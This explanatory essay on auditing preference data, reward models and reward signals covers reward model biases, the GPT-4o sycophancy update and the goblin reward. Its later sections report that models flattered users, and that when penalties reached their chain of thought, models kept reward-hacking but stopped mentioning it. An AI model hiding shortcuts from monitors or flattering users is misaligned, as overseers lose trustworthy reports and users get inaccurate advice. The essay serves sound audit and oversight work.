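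A pattern in preference data matters only if the model learns it during training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to predict which features would be strengthened by training on Dolci, an open preference dataset from the research institute Ai2. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chat model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the model's responses changed across broad features, but only 58% when they were about particular kinds of prompt. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts might be worse.

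Bhalla and colleagues also found pairs in which the winning response complied with a harmful request, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests. An ordinary safety test would have caught this drop in refusals. They also found that training made Ai2's own model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish (Ai2, 2026), a change that such a test would probably have missed.

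Removing such a behavior is harder than finding it. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the pairs with questionable fan fiction, but training still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model had seen earlier. By contrast, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the responsible pairs and retraining the model significantly reduced compliance with harmful requests. On supervised fine-tuning data, however, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that no method of choosing what to remove beat random removal for most behaviors. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. An auditor who finds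 a bad pattern should therefore ask for a test of the retrained model, because deleting the data may not fix the behavior.

An audit of preference data can also miss the source of a model's stances. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion through training. Preference training on HH-RLHF and another popular dataset barely changed them, because the paired responses differed mostly in style. Earlier fine-tuning on example responses had already set the stances, making models more neutral or more supportive on immigration depending on the dataset. Preference training could shift stances when the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, though the size of the shift depended on the training algorithm.

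### Whether the intended values reach the reward model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, start from the values that a dataset is supposed to convey and check whether a reward model trained on it rewards them. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers" that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then regressed the reward model's scores on the labels:

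r = αᵢ + Σ βₖxₖ + ε

Here r is the score, xₖ is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 otherwise, and ε is the error. The term αᵢ accounts for whatever the two responses to prompt i have in common. The coefficient βₖ, which Revel and colleagues call the *feature imprint*, is the number of points that feature k adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

One study compared two open reward models, the first trained without HH-RLHF and the second with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2 in the second model. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By this measure, the dataset had much of the effect Anthropic intended, although the second model still rewarded eloquence.

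Even so, the later model scored the human-rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had scored correctly. Revel and colleagues call this 26% "alignment resistance", but some of it may reflect bad labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right and in only 34% of those that both got wrong. A reward model that matched every label would also have learned the annotators' mistakes. The language models may also share a blind spot, which agreement between them cannot rule out.

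Revel and colleagues also rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by about three points, and changes in how positive a response sounded were the only significant cause. This method can find only the spoilers someone thought to list, so an auditor might take the list from a sparse autoencoder and then test the reward model directly with their own inputs.

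### What an auditor should request

Public datasets may be a poor guide to private ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most developers of leading models do not disclose their preference pairs. The models that wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset, were also far weaker than today's. An auditor therefore needs the company's own pairs and records of how the company made them.

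The auditor should ask how the company sampled the responses in its preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. The usual method is to have a model write each response independently. When a model wrote four responses this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. If a company used the usual method, an auditor should expect its data to contain little information about preferences for values that models rarely express.

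The annotators' instructions determine what a label means. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers on the harmlessness task to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two responses. It mostly let them decide what counted as harmful, and some wrote about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. An auditor who hasn't read the instructions might assume that a "harmless" response was safe, when the crowdworker had only judged it less harmful than the other one.

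An auditor also needs information about the annotators, because averages hide disagreements between them. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred prose to lists, although annotators overall strongly preferred lists, and the effect of mentioning sustainability varied with annotators' politics and country. Code numbers and broad demographic categories are enough for this kind of analysis, so the company can withhold names. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis, but an auditor with records of hours and workload could test it.

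Finally, the auditor should request each annotator's individual labels, including ties and repeated judgments. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied, an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The auditor can't see such disagreements in a dataset with one final label per pair. If the company kept only those final labels, the auditor can pay new annotators to relabel a sample and count how often the answer changes.

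## Auditing reward models

Even a thorough audit of preference data does not establish what a reward model learned from it. The data contain a fixed set of comparisons, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores new responses, many of them unlike any in the data. Training also makes the chat model more likely to produce high-scoring responses, so responses that the reward model overrates tend to become more common.

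To build an ordinary reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x and response y inside the network, and w is a list of learned weights. The reward model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the score, which comes without any explanation.

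On the other hand, an auditor who has the reward model can score any text they like, including responses that no labeler ever saw.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every possible one-token answer. There were about 128,000 answers for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emojis and bits of code. Nine of the ten models were among the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

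Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one ranked "LOVE" first, and the Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly broken code. Both gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model's vocabulary, only a fragment of code scored lower than "homosexuals".

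Christian and colleagues compared the models with volunteers on a website who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things from Wikipedia. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items for the volunteers and 6,591st on average for the reward models. The researchers suggest that such words appear mostly in harmful or rejected examples in the training data, so the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves. They didn't check this against the data, but an auditor with the preference pairs could count how often each word appears in rejected responses.

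The models also disagreed with one another. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. Ignoring ties, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, compared with about 65% for a reward model and the volunteers. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten models, but "Sports bra" came first for another. The volunteers weren't a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, so their ranking is a rough standard. The disagreement between the reward models is harder to dismiss, so an auditor can't assume that one highly ranked reward model resembles another.

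The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, most models' scores separated good words from very good ones more sharply than bad words from terrible ones. The reverse tended to happen when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Since developers normally ask labelers which response is better, Christian and colleagues suspect reward models may be least precise among harmful responses, where precision matters for safety.

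Exhaustive scoring covers every possible answer, but only for very short answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. On "What is the best thing ever?", it found an ungrammatical string ending in "Cheers friend!" that scored 9.68. The same reward model had given "LOVE" a score of 4.56 on the one-word prompt. A chat model may never write such a string, because developers usually penalize the model during training for drifting far from its starting point.

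### Values inherited from the base model

The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models had trained both on the same preference data, which suggests that the difference came from the underlying language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with two word lists from psychology. One covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "ability"), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships ("family", "friendship").

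Across ten leading reward models and 27 ways of asking for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The researchers then looked for the same difference in Llama and Gemma themselves. They worked backward from behavior to reward, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Given two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. If the first gives a word probability p and the second gives it q, this implicit reward is log q − log p, apart from a scale and a constant. But the raw difference exaggerates words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers weighted it by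 the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If a word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the log difference is 1.1 and the score is 0.44. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log difference is 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000000003. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had one of the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

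Finally, they trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma ones, and still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. The number of pairs needed could be quite different for larger models or other values.

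Two companies could therefore pass the same audit of the same preference data and still train their chat models toward different values. An auditor needs to know which base model a company started from and should test the finished reward model directly. The evidence so far comes mostly from one-word answers. Scoring "freedom" above "love" poses little danger, but other inherited values might be more harmful.

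### Using an AI model to look for biases

Auditing with a word list only tests the words someone thought to include. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had an AI model propose biases in plain language, test them and refine the promising ones.

Their definition of a bias relies on pairs of responses that differ in a single attribute A, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". A language model makes these pairs by rewriting ordinary responses as lightly as possible. The researchers then calculate two averages:

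R(A) = average of [score with A − score without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stand-in for human judgment, and ties counted as half. An attribute is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model rewards something the judge rates as worse.

For each of 20 topics, such as medical advice or conspiracy theories, the search went as follows:

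1. Six open language models answered a set of prompts, and the reward model scored their answers.
2. An AI model read the answers with their scores and suggested attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. The researchers' program measured R(A) and J(A) for each suggestion and kept the most promising.
4. An AI model wrote variations on the survivors, and the program tested those in the same way, for five rounds of testing in all.

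The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidates across seven of the topics, and ten of them passed a strict statistical test on new prompts. The strangest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to text with extra spaces between the words. The search reached it through two wrong guesses, on prompts that asked for the assistant's political opinions:

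| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A person listing likely biases would probably have given up on typing errors after the first result. Five rounds of refinement also found more biases than a single large batch of guesses did in a small comparison with the same number of candidates, although the researchers ran each version only once.

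A more worrying bias appeared on prompts about events that never happened. The search suggested that the reward model favored responses with quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute of their own, invented details that were not obviously false. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size predicts that a labeler would choose the version with the invented details 93% of the time, but the judge chose it only 16% of the time.

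A chat model trained on Skywork's scores might not learn either habit. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the chat model sometimes writes, and none of the sampled responses in that test had triple spaces. Another of the 17 candidates, claiming to have run a search and reporting its findings, appeared in 15% of the sampled responses about made-up events. An auditor could use such frequencies to decide which biases to investigate first.

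The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model, the AI model found even faint ones, but it did best when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal among the sampled responses. The search also can't find a bias that the judge shares. But the method requires only the ability to submit text and read scores, so a company could allow such an audit without handing over the reward model.

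### Old biases in strong reward models

Developers have known for years that reward models can favor long or flattering answers, and have tried to correct this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked five reward models, including the same Skywork model, and found that the problems persist. The researchers mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a reward model had scored a wrong answer above a right one.

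| Bias | Test | Result | Did a simple fix help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad a correct mathematics answer from about 171 words to 477 and compare it with a wrong answer | An older model favored the padding; several newer ones penalized it | Yes |
| Hedging | Begin the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Position | Move the correct answer around a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% with position | For three of the five models |
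| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | It favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | No |
| Model style | Compare scores with how typical each response is of a particular language model | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | Probably not |

The length result shows that correcting a bias can create the opposite one. The newer models' developers had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, but they overcorrected, so padded correct answers lost to shorter wrong ones more often than concise correct answers did. An auditor who tested only for a preference for length would have passed these models.

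Hedging is more directly linked to safety, because a reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" trains a chat model to sound certain even when it is wrong. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged.

The simple fix works on h, the list of numbers just before the score. To remove the penalty for hedging, Fein and colleagues averaged h over many hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every response before scoring it:

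h′ = h − (p · h)p

If h were just (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4), and the first number could no longer affect the score. After the fix, the reward models more often gave hedged answers higher scores in cases they would otherwise have ranked wrongly, and they still favored direct answers in cases they ranked correctly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% with this fix alone and fell to 69.3% when the fixes for length, position and hedging were combined.

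The same fix failed for agreement with the user. Removing the direction made the reward models less likely to side with users who were wrong, but it had side effects such as making them less likely to side with users who were right. The network's representations of agreement and correctness apparently overlap, so an auditor should check how often a model sides with each group before accepting that removing a sycophancy direction solved the problem.

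These biases also appear on questions without a known answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2026) exaggerated the length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness of responses, and reward models favored the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. As *BiasReducer* (2026) points out, methods that edit a reward model usually require someone to name the bias beforehand, so a good search for biases has to come first.

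### Translating a reward model into a rubric

An auditor may want a description of everything a reward model rewards rather than a list of its faults. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method OpenAI developed for this purpose. ARGO searches for a written rubric that leads an AI judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

For each prompt x and pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the reward model implies a probability that y₁ is better. The judge reads the rubric and produces its own probability. ARGO looks for the rubric that brings the two as close together as possible:

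minimize over rubrics: E[ KL( P_RM(y₁ > y₂ | x), P_judge(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) ) ]

E is the average over the dataset. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With only two outcomes, it is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p is the reward model's probability and q is the judge's. If p is 0.9, the penalty is 0 when q is also 0.9, about 0.23 when q is 0.6 and about 1.15 when q is 0.2. A rubric is therefore penalized most when the judge contradicts the reward model on a pair where the reward model is confident.

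No formula yields the best rubric directly, so ARGO trains a language model to write rubrics, using reinforcement learning. It repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's choices match the reward model's.
3. A training update makes high-scoring rubrics more likely.
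4. The program reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's instructions to include what worked and what didn't.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The top rubric for the ordinary-user model ranked directness first, concrete deliverables such as code or lists second ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"), and accuracy fourth. It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise, a preference for a confident tone that confirms the user's view, and a possible penalty for refusing to guess.

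The experts' rubric gave top priority to providing exactly what was requested, with few extras, and second priority to accuracy. It penalized invented specifics and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast is not only due to who was judging. Still, the ordinary users' rubric describes much the same tendency that led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. An auditor could have read that rubric before any chat model was trained on those scores.

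ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that judges web pages. The rubric gave more weight to layout and typography than to whether the page worked, and in one example the reward model favored a better-looking page with broken buttons.

### How far to trust the rubric

On new pairs from the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, which makes its pattern easier to describe. But the rubrics trained on its labels may also have had a built-in advantage, because they were scored on agreement with that same model.

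At 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model choose different responses in about one pair in four. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubric is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect match. Some disagreements are probably close calls, where the reward model barely favors one response and the choice matters little. Others may not be, and the overall figure doesn't show which are which.

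The overall agreement rate also can't show whether the disagreements cluster. Suppose 5% of prompts are about medication, and the reward model favors overconfident advice on all of them. A rubric that disagreed with the reward model on every medication pair would still reach 76% agreement if it matched the reward model on 80% of the rest. An auditor can treat each line of the rubric as a lead to test, but shouldn't assume that the reward model handles medication well because the rubric doesn't mention it. The auditor should ask for agreement by topic and read the pairs where the reward model was confident and the judge disagreed.

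The rubric's structure may mislead too, because it partly reflects what the judge can apply reliably. An auditor shouldn't read its order or weights as the reward model's own. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had elaborate rules that capped the total score, for example when a response invented a citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better.

A rubric with high agreement could still give the wrong reasons because, as with preference data, a feature that predicts choices may not have caused them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for explanations of individual choices. They trained a model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, then tested each explanation by editing the responses. For example, if the stated reason was a clear list of steps, adding such a list to the losing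 response should raise its score, and removing the list from the winning response should lower its score.

The best explainer's reasons predicted the reward model's choice about 92% of the time but passed both editing tests only 48% of the time. Clumsy edits may account for some of the failures. Even so, an auditor who accepted every plausible explanation would have accepted many that the reward model's scores didn't support. The same editing test works for any line of an ARGO rubric and requires access only to the scores.

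He and colleagues also used the explanations to find six likely biases in one reward model, including padding and unnecessarily formal language. They retrained it on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from additional training, so an auditor reviewing a company's repair should ask for the same comparison.

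## Auditing the reward signals in a training run and their weights

A reward model can pass an audit and still contribute to a bad result, because most training runs add its scores to other signals. Each signal may look reasonable on its own while the total favors responses the developer didn't want.

### How reasonable signals combine badly

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. One response explains the flaws and another praises the plan. The developer scores both responses on a primary signal, which rewards accurate and useful answers, and a user-approval signal, which predicts whether the user would click thumbs-up.

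| | Primary signal | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

Accurate: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two totals are equal when w is 0.375. At a w of 0.3, the accurate answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. At 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. The primary signal still has 60% of the weight at that point, so someone who glanced at the formula would probably conclude that accuracy came first.

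Testing each change separately can miss the problem. Suppose the developer keeps the primary signal at a weight of 1 and considers adding user approval and a prediction of whether the user will keep chatting, each at a weight of 0.4. The accurate answer leads by 0.3 on the primary signal and trails by 0.5 on approval, so adding approval alone leaves it ahead by 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it also trails by 0.5 on the chat prediction, adding that signal alone leaves the same lead, but adding both puts the accurate answer behind by 0.1.

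A signal's weight can be a misleading guide to its influence, because reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt. A signal that gives all of them nearly the same score has little influence, whatever its weight. Suppose a primary signal with a weight of 0.9 favors one response by 0.02, and an approval signal with a weight of 0.1 favors another by 0.5. The primary signal contributes a difference of 0.018 and approval contributes 0.05, so the response with higher approval gets the higher total reward. This can start to happen during a run even if nobody changes the formula, because once nearly all of the model's responses do well on the primary signal, most of the remaining differences are on the other signals.

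A signal that a developer adds as a precaution can make the result worse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a reward model's scores, and two AI judges preferred its responses to those from before reinforcement learning 66.6% of the time. Two common safeguards each lowered this win rate. A length penalty cut the average response from about 420 tokens to 152, but the win rate fell to 60.4%. Scoring each response by the lower of two reward models' scores, so that the model had to satisfy both, gave a win rate of 61.4% and responses of 728 tokens.

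### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users may be a real case of reward signals combining badly. The company builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then merging them. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

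That signal had a sensible purpose, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The hands-on testers weren't told to look for it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behavior. Some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers.

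The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An auditor checking the training objective before launch could have seen a new signal derived from user approval in the list of changes and compared it with the Model Spec's warning about sycophancy. The auditor could then have scored pairs of candid and flattering responses under the old and new reward formulas. If the flattering response scored higher more often under the new formula, OpenAI would have had a warning before training the model. The auditor could also have noticed that no release test covered sycophancy, which was probably the easiest gap to fix.

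Predicting how far the model would change would have been much harder. OpenAI has not published the reward weights, so outsiders can't check whether the update crossed a threshold like the 0.375 in the example. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

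OpenAI also already knew what had gone wrong when it looked for causes. An auditor in early April would have seen several promising changes and many possible side effects. OpenAI constantly experiments with new reward signals, and an auditor who objected to every signal with a conceivable flaw would have objected to many useful ones. More realistically, the auditor could have asked OpenAI to test the update for flattery before release.

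### Tracing goblins to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a specific reward signal led the company's models to fill their answers with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly in metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

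Mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern but not why mentions of goblins became more common from one model to the next. The investigators therefore examined the training records. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared outputs the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks lead to more whimsical writing and may also have higher scores overall.

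The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not of outputs, and OpenAI didn't report how much higher the scores were.

Such a comparison can't fully separate the word's effect from the effect of the style around it. An output with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and that may be why it scored higher. An auditor could check by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little bug in your code" and scoring the response again with everything else unchanged.

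OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

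OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. An auditor who inspects only the signals used to train the current model could miss an incentive that an earlier model passed on through its outputs.

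The audit began because people noticed an odd word. A reward that slightly favored overconfident medical advice would leave no such clue. An auditor could use the same records to compare scores for thousands of words and phrases without waiting for a complaint, but some would appear to affect the score by chance, and others only because they are more common in better answers. A rubric from a method like ARGO might have shown that the reward favored whimsical metaphors, but it could easily have left out a detail as small as goblins.

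### Penalties that reach the wrong text

A reward formula can be correct while the training code passes the wrong text to one of its signals. For example, the code might pass a signal the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may keep misbehaving but learn not to mention it.

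Google found evidence of this in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

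Google's longer account is in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer terms related to reward hacking over the course of training, but features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. An auditor who monitored only the words would have reported a large improvement while the behavior was getting worse.

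As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start without mentioning 11 of them. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the features did, it would take 126 at the end and leave 36.4% of them, about 46, unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google also examined a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The evidence comes from a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

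Anthropic has made a similar mistake with models it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Anthropic disclosed both errors itself.

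Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random examples of the exact text sent to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, provided the reader knew that the reasoning shouldn't be there. If 8% of examples contain the error, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one example in 10,000 contains an error, the chance is about 1%.

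A better, automated test changes the reasoning in a sample of outputs, leaves everything else the same and checks whether the score moves. If it moves by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader has access to the reasoning. Redwood Research also suggests focusing some checks on especially influential parts of training, since the smaller error was concentrated near the end. As an outsider, it estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most such errors.

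### How often to check during training

All of these problems developed during training, so a single inspection beforehand could have missed them. But continuous checking is expensive, and a developer has to decide how to spend a limited budget.

The same experiment that tested the length penalty also compared different schedules of automatic checks. These "audits" check a model's outputs rather than its reward formula. During training, the model normally received a score s from a weak reward model. With some probability, the training program instead looked up a score g from a better source and used this formula:

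R = g − F × max(0, s − g − τ)

The difference s − g is the amount by which the weak reward model overrated the response. The program applied no penalty for overrating up to τ and subtracted F for every point beyond that. Suppose s is 3, g is 1 and τ is 1, so the response is one point over the limit. With F at 50, the reward is 1 − 50 = −49. With F at 5, it is 1 − 5 = −4.

Wang and colleagues kept the probability of a check times the fine, F, equal to 1. The average fine for such a response was therefore the same whether checks were rare and fines large or checks were frequent and fines small. A classic economic theory of crime predicts that the two arrangements deter equally well.

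| Checks during training | Responses checked | F | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Better score, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Every response, no fine | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild checks worked better than rare, severe ones, which barely improved on no checks, according to the judges. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the way reinforcement learning uses scores. A rare but enormous penalty dominates the training step where it occurs, so a few unlucky responses have an outsized effect on the model.

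Frequent checks also use more resources, and they give the better score more influence over training even without a fine. At a 5% check rate, the better score alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding the fine raised it by a further 2.9, so most of the gain seems to have come from the fine. The researchers didn't run the same comparison at 20%. Raising the check rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of checks but added only half a point to the win rate.

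They also tried checking responses selectively. The program looked up the better score whenever the weak reward model rated a response much higher than a second weak reward model did. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, but the two models' scores diverged further as training went on, so the program checked 8.2% of responses rather than the planned 5%. The benefit per check was about the same as for random checks at 5%.

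If a fixed threshold triggers the checks, a model may also learn to stay just below it. Random checks have no threshold to learn. With targeted checks, responses just under the threshold were 3.7% more common than expected, compared with 0.1% with random checks. The margin of error on the difference narrowly includes zero, so this is only weak evidence.

The model in these runs had 1.7 billion parameters, and most conditions had only three runs. The better scores came from two larger reward models in the Skywork series, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had found that a Skywork model rewarded invented details. A company's best scorer will have faults too, and frequent checks would train the model on those faults. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about how often a regulator should visit a company.

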